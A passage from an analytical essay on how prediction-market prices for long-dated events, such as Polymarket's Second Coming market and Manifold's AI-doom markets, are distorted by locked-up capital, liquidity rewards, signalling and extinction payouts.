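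In three of the four rows, NO paid somewhat more than a Treasury bill, which is reasonable because the buyer risks the platform failing or settling the question wrongly. In January 2026 NO paid less than a bill, so the price was inside the no-trade range and traders had no reason to deposit new money. Those who already had dollars on Polymarket might still have bought. The price has stayed within a couple of cents above or below the threshold, and someone who read it as a probability would have concluded that there was up to a one-in-20 chance of Christ returning within the year.

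Few people correct the price, partly because doing so ties up a lot of money. With YES at 2.9 cents, a trader who wanted to make $29,000 had to put up $971,000 and wait until the end of the year, according to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*.

Explaining why anyone buys YES is harder. The AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman tried in March 2025. Protos reports that he ruled out sincere believers, people buying for a joke, and people hoping that Polymarket would settle the question wrongly. His friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket, offered a better explanation, which was that the YES buyers were betting that other traders would run short of cash.

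Suppose a trader has paid 97 cents for NO and then sees a much better bet on a mayoral election. She can free her money only by selling the NO share, and she may accept 95 cents to do it quickly. If many NO holders sell at once, NO gets cheaper and YES gets more expensive. Somebody who bought YES at 3 cents can then sell it at 5 cents, making a profit without believing that Christ will return.

Something like this happened in the 2024 US presidential election. About a week before the vote, traders could buy YES on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, or on Donald Trump winning Massachusetts, for about 0.3 cents. On election day those shares cost about 1.5 cents. The price rose because NO holders were selling to get cash for other election bets, not because either candidate had become more popular in those states. Anyone who had bought YES in October could sell for about five times what they paid.

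In the formula, *r* had gone up. A trader who can make a quick profit elsewhere demands a high return on money she locks up. With nine months to go, a rise in *r* from 4% to 8% lifts the threshold from 2.9 to 5.6 cents. Buying YES on the Second Coming is therefore partly a bet on how much Polymarket's traders will want cash later in the year.

Neyman may have dismissed the jokers too quickly, since plenty of people would spend a few hundred dollars on a joke. Another motive for offering to buy YES is the reward Polymarket pays traders for keeping orders open. According to the Polymarket Guide, the platform divides a daily sum among orders that are large enough and close enough to the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers. When the midpoint is below 10 cents, a trader has to post both buy and sell orders to qualify. A trader who wants the reward will therefore offer to buy YES at 2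 or 3 cents even if they think it is worthless.

### How a side bet moved the price

The 2026 market is much bigger than its predecessor, and its volume had passed $70 million by December 2026. The amount at stake is smaller, because volume includes the same dollar each time it changes hands. Parry found that YES had cost between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year.

Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* covers every trade from late November 2025 to 20 February 2026. On balance, 8,648 accounts were betting on NO and 1,522 on YES, but the four largest YES holders had 71.8% of that side's shares. On 1 February, one account made three purchases that made up 98.8% of the YES shares bought that day by traders accepting existing offers. When a few accounts can set a price in an afternoon, that price is weak evidence of what thousands of traders think.

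In early February Polymarket opened a second market, on whether YES in the first would trade above 5 cents. According to Struct, the rules required the price to be above 5 cents for most minutes of a single hour just after midnight New York time on 17 February. Anyone who held YES in the second market therefore had a reason to buy YES in the first.

The price of YES in the Second Coming market had been about 2.5 cents and rose to 4.7 cents on 10 February. It never reached 5 cents, so the second market paid its YES holders nothing after more than $665,000 of trading (Edelstein 2026, *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*). Polymarket advertised the rising odds on social media. The economist Rajiv Sethi, quoted by Edelstein, wrote that most traders understood the likelihood to be "precisely zero" and were trying to outguess one another.

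YES still cost about 4 cents on 19 February, two days after the second market had closed. On the evening of 17 February, a user had made the price much harder to move by adding about $70,000 to the rewards for waiting orders in the Second Coming market. The user did this by accident, according to *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026).

Telonex calculates that the waiting orders could have filled a $100,000 purchase of YES only 4.3% of the time before the extra rewards, and always could afterwards. Raising the price by a cent became 7.8 times as expensive, which should discourage manipulation, but lowering it by a cent became 12.7 times as expensive. Evidently, the price in a busy market with plenty of orders can stay at a level that nearly everyone in it knows is too high, because traders place those orders to collect rewards, and the orders don't make it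 worthwhile to lock up 96 cents for ten months.

### Long-dated prices on other questions

Gebele and Matthes tested the same idea across Polymarket. They treated every price as a probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. To isolate the discount, they selected markets where one side had traded at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and had not later collapsed. From these they took the highest prices for each length of time before settlement. They assumed that traders had almost no doubt left about those outcomes, so the remaining gap to $1 was the cost of waiting.

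Traders seemed to require average yearly returns of 3.06% to 6.89%, depending on how strictly Gebele and Matthes defined the highest prices. With those returns, the lock-up formula gives a ten-year doom market a threshold of 26 to 49 cents. This is a long extrapolation, since most of the contracts they studied settled in under a year.

They then tested how much of the error in long-dated prices the discount could explain. Without any correction, near-certain contracts were priced too low, and the gap between price and payout grew by about 6 cents for each extra year to settlement. Dividing the prices by the estimated discount removed between 48% and 88% of that growth. The result held when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another. The estimated discount may still be too large, because traders can have real doubts about a "near-certain" outcome, and those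 doubts tend to be greater when the deadline is further away. Any doubt left in the sample makes the return traders require look higher than it is.

Maresca describes an earlier study in which Page and Clemen examined 1,787 markets on Intrade, a betting exchange that has since closed. They found that in markets with more than 100 days to run, prices near 20 and 80 cents were 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50%.

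The economist Werner Antweiler offered an explanation in 2012. When YES is cheap, a NO buyer must lock up far more money than a YES buyer to win the same amount. At a price near 20 cents, a 2-cent error earns a YES buyer 11.1% but a NO buyer only 2.5%. If traders can earn 8% elsewhere, they will correct a price that is too low but not one that is too high.

To separate this effect from the greater uncertainty of distant events, Maresca ran 400 simulated markets. Each had ten traders, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. Half were told to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. The event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability, which gave it a good but imperfect estimate. The event was four days away in some markets and two years away in others. Traders could put money they didn't spend on shares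 into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one paying 10% on average.

When the event was two years away, the traders held only 17% of their wealth in the market at the end, compared with 75% when it was four days away. Yet the price was only slightly less accurate, with its average error rising from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points. Antweiler's theory, adapted to the experiment, predicted that a 5% event would trade at about 11 cents, an error of about 6 points.

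The no-trade range may explain how both results are possible. For a trader who believes 5% and can earn 4% a year, the range for a two-year contract runs from 4.6 to 12.2 cents. Any price in that range is stable, including the right one. Some people in the Second Coming market had reason to push the price towards the top, as a joke or to win a side bet, but Maresca's traders had neither motive and so had little reason to do it.

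Other research suggests that lock-up is only one of several things that distort long-dated prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to calculate a slope that relates the odds in the price to how often the event happened. A slope of 1 means the prices were accurate, and a higher slope means they were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 1.32 more than a month before a market closed and 0.99 in the last hour. At a slope of 1.32, a contract priced at 10 cents pays out about 5% of the time.

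Lock-up is probably not the whole explanation for the squeeze. It makes money equally unavailable whatever the subject, so the squeeze should be similar across subjects. But in markets more than a month from closing, Le found a slope of 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment. The study left out prices below 5 cents, where many catastrophe markets trade.

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that people who bought shares below 10 cents would have lost 19.3 cents per dollar if they had held them to settlement. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true loss could be zero. It also depends on how the markets are weighted, and giving every group of related questions equal weight turns the loss into a 4.1% gain.

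They also tested the lock-up explanation directly. In some groups of questions, only one outcome can happen, and Polymarket lets traders use the same collateral for several of the questions. Betting against an overpriced outcome then ties up less cash, so if lock-up caused the overpricing, people who buy unlikely outcomes should lose less. Instead, they lost 25.8 cents per dollar where traders could share collateral, compared with 9.8 cents where they could not. This suggests that most of the overpricing of unlikely outcomes has some other cause. It doesn't show that sharing collateral made the losses worse, because the two groups covered different events.

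Prices can also change over time because news arrives. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that the balance between private information and noise changes as an event approaches, as when weather forecasts improve closer to the day. The bias can therefore change even if traders don't mind having their money tied up. The Second Coming markets are useful for isolating the effect of tied-up money partly because no such news arrives.

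### Paying traders to wait

Exchanges can lower the threshold by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. At the start of December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to users in the United States who kept at least $250 in their accounts. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on a list of markets. The list includes the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027, but not the Second Coming.

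If an exchange pays interest at a yearly rate *i* on the value of a NO share, the share has to earn only the difference between *i* and *r*. The trader should now buy NO if

*q* > 1 − ((1 + *i*) / (1 + *r*))^*T*

| Time to deadline | Threshold with 3.5% interest, if savings pay 4% | Threshold with 3.5% interest, if stocks pay 7% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 4 years | 1.9% | 12.5% |
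| 10 years | 4.7% | 28.3% |
| 74 years (end of 2100) | 30.0% | 91.5% |

For someone who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account, interest almost eliminates the no-trade range over a few years. It narrows the range much less for someone who would otherwise own stocks. The last row also assumes that the rate will hold until 2100, which neither company promises.

In Maresca's simulation, paying traders interest at the safe rate removed about 83% of the extra error in the two-year markets, and the traders' holdings rose from 17% to 62% of their wealth. Evidence from real markets is weaker but consistent with this. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts cost closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, though the two exchanges differ in many other ways.

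Gebele and Matthes also point out that paying interest on selected markets could backfire. A trader can buy both YES and NO in the presidential market, which together always pay $1, and collect 4% a year with no risk except that of the platform. Traders would then compare every other bet on Polymarket with that return. Someone who might have bought NO on the Second Coming for a 3% return could earn more from the pair without withdrawing her money. They had not yet seen a clear effect of this kind in the data.

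A loan can have the same effect as interest. Manifold has experimented with lending users mana against their open bets, so that they can use part of their stake again before the question settles. Suppose a site lends a trader half the price of a NO share, free of interest, until the deadline. Her threshold for a ten-year market falls from 32 to 19 cents, because she gives up the 4% on only half of her stake.

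Sharing collateral frees most of a trader's money but does not lower the overall threshold. Suppose a group has five questions, four on doom in successive periods over the next ten years and the fifth on no doom in that time. A trader who buys NO on all four periods can convert those shares into $3 in cash and one YES share on "no doom". With a 4% return, Gebele and Matthes' formula gives an average threshold of about 8 cents per period. The four thresholds still add up to 32 cents, the same as in the single ten-year market, because the "no doom" share pays nothing until the ten years are over.

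The most complete solution is to hold the stakes in whatever the traders would otherwise have owned. Warren Buffett and the investment firm Protégé Partners did this in their ten-year bet on whether an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds, keeping the stakes in bonds and later in shares. If a NO share cost a fraction of a unit of a stock index fund and paid one unit, a trader who would have held the fund anyway would give up nothing by waiting, so her threshold would be zero for any deadline.

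That would bring the price closer to what traders believe in a market on a 2032 election, but closer to zero in a market on extinction, because a trader with *m* = 0 would again buy NO at any price, whether she thought the risk was 1% or 90%.

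## Deciding whether an observed price is too low, noise or signalling

On 12 June 2026, the price in Dillard's Manifold market on doom before 2100 was 14%. A trader who has no use for money after extinction would pay nothing for a YES share. So either other people buy YES for other reasons, or nobody gains enough by pushing the price down. What we can learn from the 14% depends on who buys YES and why.

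### Buyers who expect to lose

Manifold can show a price above zero even if nobody has bought YES. A new market normally starts at 50%. The site itself sells both YES and NO shares, and a formula adjusts the price after each trade, so each purchase of NO lowers it a little. Buying NO becomes less attractive as the price falls. At 4%, a trader spends 96 mana to gain 4, and in a market on 2100 she waits more than 70 years for them. Part of a low price on extinction may therefore remain only because traders lost interest in buying NO.

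But people do buy YES, some of them to state an opinion. They see 8%, think 20% would be closer to the truth, and buy shares to push the price up. This costs them very little. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so a user can bet 100 on extinction before 2100 and still have 900. If humanity survives, she loses the 100 mana, but not until 2100. Until then, the site counts the shares as part of her wealth at their current price.

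Supporters of play money see this as an advantage. A trader who only wants profit will prefer NO to YES on doom whatever she believes, so a market should give a better estimate if its traders care less about profit and more about being right. That is a fair point, but people who don't mind losing mana may have aims besides accuracy.

Signalling means trading to show others what one believes or cares about, and accepting a loss for it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people often make forecasts to start a conversation, get attention or build a reputation. He retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. A trader who buys YES so that journalists will quote a higher number is also making a forecast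 for its effect on the audience.

Someone trading on her opinion stops buying when the price reaches her own probability estimate, while a signaller has a reason to keep buying as long as people are watching. Signallers can also buy NO, for instance to show that they find talk of doom silly. Their losses on either side are evidence that they care about the issue, but not that they are well informed.

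Other traders are just careless. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100, had two traders and a total volume of 230 mana. Its prices ranged from 4% to 66%, depending on which event traders had to assume.

Those prices are barely consistent with one another. The price was 34% if AI takes over much of government administration before 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. One of the two must happen, so the overall chance has to be between 8% and 34%. A second pair, on whether revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030, implies an overall chance between 5% and 13%. A third, on whether anyone shuts down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power, implies one between 13% and 45%. The only number in all three ranges is 13%, which would be right only if revenue were certain to keep doubling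 and nobody would shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050. The two traders probably set each price without looking at the others.

Kendiukhov's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* offers 13 possible answers. In the same month, it had nine traders and a volume of 496 mana. Four answers stood at exactly 28% and five at exactly 20%. Meta, which builds AI models, had the same price as Nvidia, which sells chips, and as a terrorist using open-source tools. Hardly anyone has traded on these figures, though a journalist could quote any of them as "the market's estimate".

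### Selling the share before the end

The last motive is resale. A trader who thinks other people will become more afraid of AI can buy YES now and sell it to them later, while everyone is still alive.

This plan fails among fully rational traders. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2029, money is worthless to every trader after extinction, and every trader knows this about the others. On the last day, a YES share can pay only if humanity dies that day, so nobody will buy it. A buyer on the day before could profit only by reselling the share on the last day, and she knows nobody will buy it then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so nobody buys YES today.

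In symbols, let *V* be the most anyone would pay for a share today, and *V*′ what it will sell for in a year if humanity survives. If the trader saves her money instead, she will have *V*(1 + *r*) in the same outcome. She is indifferent when

*V* = *V*′ / (1 + *r*)

The chance that humanity dies during the year drops out, as it did when she compared NO with savings. If the share is worth zero at the deadline, the formula gives it a value of zero in every earlier year.

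For the same reason, a single dependable buyer near the end stops the price from unravelling to zero. Suppose traders expect that somebody will still pay 2.5 cents just before the deadline, as a joke or to make a statement. With five years to go and *r* at 4%, a purely selfish trader can then pay up to 2.1 cents, although she would never hold the share to the end. The buyer doesn't have to exist, as long as she thinks enough other people believe in one.

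News gives her a better opportunity. Say YES costs 4 cents, and she sees a 30% chance that a frightening event will push it to 8 cents within a year. Otherwise, she expects it to fall to 3 cents as the deadline approaches. On average she can sell for 4.5 cents, a gain of 12.5%, well above what her savings would earn. The trade still doesn't depend on her own belief about doom. She needs a frightening event that people survive, much as the buyers of YES on the Second Coming needed other traders to run short of cash.

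Resale can't make YES holders better off as a group. If humanity survives, every share ends at zero, so an early buyer's profit from selling is a later buyer's loss. If people buy YES mainly to resell it, the market therefore depends on a steady supply of new buyers, and the price reflects how traders expect those buyers to feel about the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, created a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Manifold is due to cancel it in 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, traders can gain only by buying low and selling high, and can use the profit for other bets. Neither side can collect anything for being right about extinction, so NO buyers lose the advantage they have in an ordinary doom market.

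### Three prices and five tests

Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025* shows the January 2025 prices of two related doom markets. These markets and Dillard's have deadlines ranging from one year to more than 70 years away.

| Doom before | Date of price | YES price | Threshold at 4% | Yearly return on NO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | January 2025 | 1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 2030 | January 2025 | 4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
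| 2100 | 12 June 2026 | 14% | 94.4% | 0.2% |

The market on 2100 is by far the busiest of the doom markets described here. Its 814 traders have traded about 4.2 million mana, or 5,200 each, which is roughly five times what a new user receives. The market on 2026 has ended, and everyone who held YES to the deadline lost their stake.

Such prices have four possible explanations. They may be too low because traders believe the risk is higher but have little incentive to bet on that belief. They may be noise left over from careless trades. They may come from signalling, or they may work as an opinion poll weighted by the mana each person bets. These explanations imply different results on five tests.

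| Test | Too low | Noise | Signalling | Opinion poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the price inside the no-trade range? | Yes, towards the bottom | Yes, anywhere | Yes, possibly near the top | Yes, anywhere |
| Do prices for successive deadlines imply a sensible yearly risk? | Yes, but lower than traders believe | No | Only by accident | Yes, if the same people trade in each market |
| Is extinction from any cause priced at least as high as doom? | Yes | Either order | No, AI gets more attention | Yes, if the same people trade in both |
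| What moves the price? | News a little, easier loans push it down | Single large trades | Publicity, often briefly | News that changes minds |
| How does it compare with forecasts made without a stake? | Lower | No pattern | Higher | Close to forecasts by similar people |

All three prices pass the first test easily. A NO share in Dillard's market cost 86 cents per dollar of payout, a return of 16% over more than 73 years. Manifold users can't put mana in a savings account, but they can bet it on questions that will settle this month, and a skilled trader probably earns much more than 4% a year that way. A patient profit-seeker would have no more reason to step in at 5% or 50% than at 14%. This result fits every explanation, but it makes signallers with a lot of mana a less likely one, because they could have pushed the price much higher before anyone gained by holding NO against them.

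### Whether the deadlines make sense

In January 2025, the two shorter markets priced humanity's survival until 2026 at 99% and until 2030 at 96%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 97% chance of surviving the four years in between, or a risk of about 0.8% a year, compared with 1% for 2025. Manifold rounds its prices to whole percentages, so the two yearly risks are close enough to count as the same, and somebody could sincerely believe that the risk is roughly constant at that level.

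The prices for longer deadlines are stranger. In early 2025, Manifold's markets on human extinction from AI before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%. Taken literally, these prices imply a risk of about 0.3% a year from 2030 to 2060, then at most 0.01% a year for the next 90 years.

Similar prices across markets with different distant deadlines could make sense. Many people who worry about AI expect one dangerous period, when machines first become much more capable than humans, and think that a civilization that survives it will be fairly safe. But the same prices would appear if most traders had a single number in mind for "AI kills everyone at some point" and gave it in every market with a distant deadline, so we can't tell from prices alone which explanation is right.

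The prices are evidence against pure noise, because random trades would not put the one-year market at 1%, the five-year market at 4% and all the distant ones near 12%. At least some traders are responding to the deadline. Lock-up alone doesn't determine the prices either. If eager YES buyers had pushed each market to the top of its no-trade range, the price would have been about 75% for 2060 and 99% for 2150.

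### Whether any cause costs more than one cause

Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. Manifold has a market on extinction from any cause by 2030. In a comment that seems to date from 2023, the market's creator noted that its price was lower than the price of a market on extinction from AI by the same date.

The creator blamed the conjunction fallacy, people's habit of finding a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it, and the wrong incentives that an extinction market gives traders. The markets' definitions don't justify the prices, since the market on any cause counts only biological humans. It would settle as YES if everybody had moved their minds into computers, and the YES buyers might then still be able to collect their mana.

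In an election market, traders would remove such an error within minutes. Suppose a YES share on extinction from AI costs 14 cents and one on extinction from any cause costs 10. A trader can buy YES on any cause for 10 cents and NO on AI for 86. She spends 96 cents in total, and at least one of the shares will pay a dollar whatever happens.

But if money is worthless to her after extinction, she wastes the 10 cents she spends on the YES share. The NO share alone costs 86 cents and pays the same dollar if humanity survives, which is the only outcome where she can spend it. So nobody has a profit motive to raise the price of extinction from any cause. Buying NO would lower the price of doom, but that is profitable only if the price is already above the no-trade range. The error can therefore last for years, even if the traders are skilled.

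If the prices were merely too low, this test should have come out the other way, because a trader who discounts every extinction payout by the same amount will still pay at least as much for the broader event. Signalling fits the result better, since people who want to show concern about AI have little reason to buy shares on asteroids. The result also fits if each market works as an opinion poll of a different group of people.

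Forecasters on Metaculus, where nobody trades, may have made a similar mistake. In October 2025, 76 of them gave a combined 2% on lbiii's question of whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100. A month later, the forecast on jzima's question about extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%. The first probability could properly be higher, because that question also covers worlds with a few thousand survivors. But at face value, the two forecasts imply that a few people survive to 2100 in at least half of these AI disasters. Rounding could account for much of the gap, so the evidence is weaker than on Manifold, but it suggests that trading isn't the only cause of the error.

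### Whether the price follows the news

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Shortly afterwards, a Manifold market on doom before 2030 stood at about 25%. By January 2025, the price on that question was 4%.

Some fall was due, because less time was left for the event to happen. At a constant yearly risk, a 25% chance over six and a half years becomes a 20% chance over five. It is hard to name any event in between that would explain the rest of the drop, from 20% to 4%. AI was advancing quickly, and nobody had found a reliable way to control a system more capable than its makers. In 2023 one user held a large block of the YES shares, and the publicity around the statement may have brought in others who later lost interest. The drop looks more like the result of signalling or noise than of a change in well-informed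 opinion.

The price for 2100 has been much steadier. It was 12% to 13% in early 2025 and 14% in June 2026, after more than a year of rapid progress in AI. Traders may have already expected that progress, or few of them may have bothered to trade again in a market that settles in 2100.

A better opportunity for this test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano then wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term".

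Anyone with Manifold's price charts can compare prices in late August with those in October. A rise should last if traders changed their minds, but fade once the story leaves the news if they were signalling. The list of trades matters as much as the chart, because one enthusiastic user can move the price as far as a hundred persuaded ones.

Easier loans against NO shares complicate the comparison, because they can lower the price of extinction without anyone changing their mind. One can rule this out by checking a long-dated market on a different subject, such as whether somebody will land on Mars by 2050. A change in loans or interest should move the prices of unlikely outcomes there too, but a warning about AI should not. The Manifold prices from 2023, 2025 and 2026 are too far apart in time for this check, because news, loans and the traders all had time to change between them.

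### Whether forecasters without a stake say something else

The Metaculus question covers almost the same event as Dillard's market and has the same deadline. The forecast was 2%, and the market price eight months later was 14%. If anything, the forecast should have been higher than the price, because the Metaculus question also includes disasters with a few thousand survivors.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict rare events, has newer figures for a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a panel of experts who estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050. The paper also introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from leading AI models. According to Harford, those forecasts are less than 0.5% by 2030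 and less than 5% by 2050.

Extinction must be less likely than that. How much less is a matter of judgement, but the institute asked about both events in a 2022 tournament, and Hadshar gives the results. For 2050, experts on AI put the probability of extinction at about a fifth of that of the catastrophe (1.1% against 5%). Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of forecasting ordinary questions, put it at about a twenty-fifth (0.03% against 0.73%). Applying those ratios to the panel's 2% gives a chance of extinction by 2050 of about 0.1% to 0.4%.

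The panel's forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 0.08% that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. Even the 1% figure is only a quarter of Manifold's January 2025 price for human extinction.

So the market price is higher than these forecasts at every date where the two can be compared. This is some evidence against the view that the prices are too low, but the forecasts could be too low as well. Metaculus users have reasons to answer zero on extinction, including that they wouldn't be alive to collect their points if it happened. AI models don't have that incentive, but they have presumably learned a good deal from what human forecasters wrote. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI models now equal or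 beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this extends to other kinds.

Some well-placed people are far more worried than either group. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of extinction within the next few decades. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Whether a price of 14% looks high or low depends much more on which of these people one believes than on anything to do with betting.

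### The case that prices are too low

Yudkowsky's market offers the most direct evidence that the advantage NO buyers usually have lowers prices, because they had no such advantage there. In early 2025 it stood at 13%, while an ordinary Manifold market on the same event with the same deadline stood at 5%.

The two markets may also have had different traders. People who follow Yudkowsky's work are more likely to find his market, and they are more worried about AI than most. Nobody has separated this effect from the effect of the rules, though Manifold could do so by randomly assigning each user to one version.

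Even if the rules explained the whole gap, nobody could use the gap to correct other prices. For a trader with a belief of 13% to break even at 5 cents, *m* would have to be 0.35, meaning a dollar after extinction would be worth 35 cents to her. That makes no sense when nobody would survive to spend it. The people who bought at 5 cents had some reason other than the payout, so the break-even formula doesn't apply to them.

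A second argument is that people with inside information may stay away from extinction markets. In May 2023, Manifold had a market on whether a prominent statement about AI risk would come out by the end of the month. Several people who knew in advance about the public statement on extinction bought YES, and one signatory pushed the price from 59% to 92% less than half an hour before the announcement. That market could pay them within days. An engineer who learns something alarming about a new model has no such reason to buy YES on extinction, so the price may never reflect the information that would make it useful.

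Some traders understand this. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. He wrote that this leaves traders betting on the narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still settles its markets. Traders who think this way will buy less YES than their beliefs alone would suggest.

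All this suggests only that worried traders buy less YES than they would if it could pay them. It doesn't show that the price is below the true risk. When a worried trader holds back, the price stays below her own estimate of the risk, but that estimate may be much too high.

### The case that prices are uninformative

The sceptic can point to the no-trade range, which for the market on 2100 runs from zero to 94%. A careless bet in an election market attracts people who profit by reversing it, but in a doom market the mistake can remain. The price then depends on who happened to trade, in what order and with how much mana, and it could be too high or too low.

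The market on extinction from any cause fits this account well. So do the fall from 25% to 4% and the two Manifold markets on doom before 2030. Those two markets stood at 5% and 13% in the same month, so someone quoting "the Manifold price" could have picked either.

The account is right for the market with two traders and probably for most of the small ones, but it is overstated for the market on 2100. That market has more than 800 traders, so careless bets partly cancel out, and its price hardly moved between early 2025 and June 2026. Markets with shorter deadlines also had lower prices, as they should. The traders' opinions are therefore consistent enough to keep the prices in order, even if they aren't careful estimates of the risk.

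### The case for reading the price as a poll

If most people on both sides trade to state an opinion, the price summarizes those opinions and can be read like a poll, starting with who took part. Manifold users say that many of the site's early members came from LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and where extinction from AI is a constant topic. Such a sample should give a higher number than Metaculus forecasters or an expert panel, and it does. Treating the price as a poll explains the test results better than the alternatives do, as long as each market has its own mix of people.

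The price also gives more weight to people who bet more. A user who has won 100,000 mana on football can move it more than a hundred newcomers combined, though skill at predicting football may have little to do with skill at predicting AI. People who don't trade at all have no effect on the price, and neither do people who think it is already about right.

The hardest part is interpreting a 14% result, because traders in this poll only choose a side and don't give a probability. In Manski's model, the price equals the share of the money that is on YES. Leaving aside the shares that Manifold itself sells, a price of 14% would mean that 14 of every 100 mana are on YES. The traders who bet those 14 think the risk is above 14%, and those who bet the other 86 think it is below.

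The average belief could then be anywhere from 2% to 26%. It would be 2% if the YES buyers all put the probability just above 14% and everyone else puts it at zero, and 26% if the YES buyers are certain of extinction and everyone else is just below 14%. The lower figure matches the Metaculus forecast, and the upper one is slightly above Amodei's estimate.

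## Correcting prices on events linked to extinction

Someone who can't trust a price on extinction might turn to markets that do pay out, such as those on when advanced AI will arrive. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket saw an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system as smart as a person, in the following year. Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

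If AGI arrives and nothing terrible happens, a market on its arrival pays the winners as usual. But some traders think AGI could kill everyone, perhaps before the exchange has paid them, and this changes what they will pay for a share even though the question isn't about extinction.

### Pricing an event as if survival were certain

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by a market's deadline. She thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die before the market settles if AGI arrives, and she is sure that humanity will survive if it doesn't. This example ignores the cost of locking up her money.

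A trader considers 100 equally likely futures. AGI arrives in 50 of them, and in 10 of those 50 it kills everyone before the exchange pays. She can spend money in the other 90, and AGI has arrived in 40 of those, so her break-even price for a YES share is 40/90, or about 44 cents. If she put the chance of extinction after AGI at 60%, 70 futures would be left, 20 of them with AGI, and her break-even price would be about 29 cents.

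She is pricing the event as if she knew that humanity would survive. For any event E,

P(E given survival) = P(E) × (1 − P(extinction given E)) / (1 − P(extinction))

where "extinction" means extinction before the market settles. In the first example this is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9. If AGI were certain to kill everyone in time, the formula would give a price of zero, as for a market on doom.

The earlier break-even rule, *q* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*), gives the same answer if *m* is her chance of surviving when the event happens divided by her chance of surviving when it doesn't, which is 0.8 here. Because only the ratio matters, a danger that is equally likely either way doesn't affect the price. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone whether or not AGI arrives. Her chance of survival is then 72% with AGI and 90% without it, so the ratio is still 0.8 and the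 price is still 44 cents. Fear of extinction therefore distorts an election price only if traders think the risk depends on who wins.

### Working back from a quoted price

If extinction is possible only when the event happens, and *a* is the risk in that case, *m* is 1 − *a*. The earlier formula for getting from a price to a belief then becomes

*p* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*))

In spring 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 at 44%, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The table shows corrected values for that price and for Manifold's price of about 50%, assuming for now that any extinction would come before traders collect their winnings.

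| Extinction risk if AGI arrives | Belief behind a price of 44% | Belief behind a price of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 44.5% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| 45% | 58.8% | 64.5% |
| 60% | 66.3% | 71.4% |

Two of these risks come from forecasting sites. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 142 Metaculus users on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was 2%. In April 2026, Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers* listed a related market, "Doom if AGI by 2040?", at 45%. A reader who prefers the 45% figure would add about 15 percentage points to the price, while the 2% figure requires no correction.

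Neither is a reliable input, because both questions have the payout problem that the correction is meant to fix. Manifold's 45% is also hard to reconcile with its other prices. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2036, it has at least that chance of arriving by 2040, so a 45% risk of doom if it does implies at least a 22% chance of doom overall. Dillard's market priced doom before 2100 at 14%. The conditional market may count disasters short of extinction, which would explain some of the gap.

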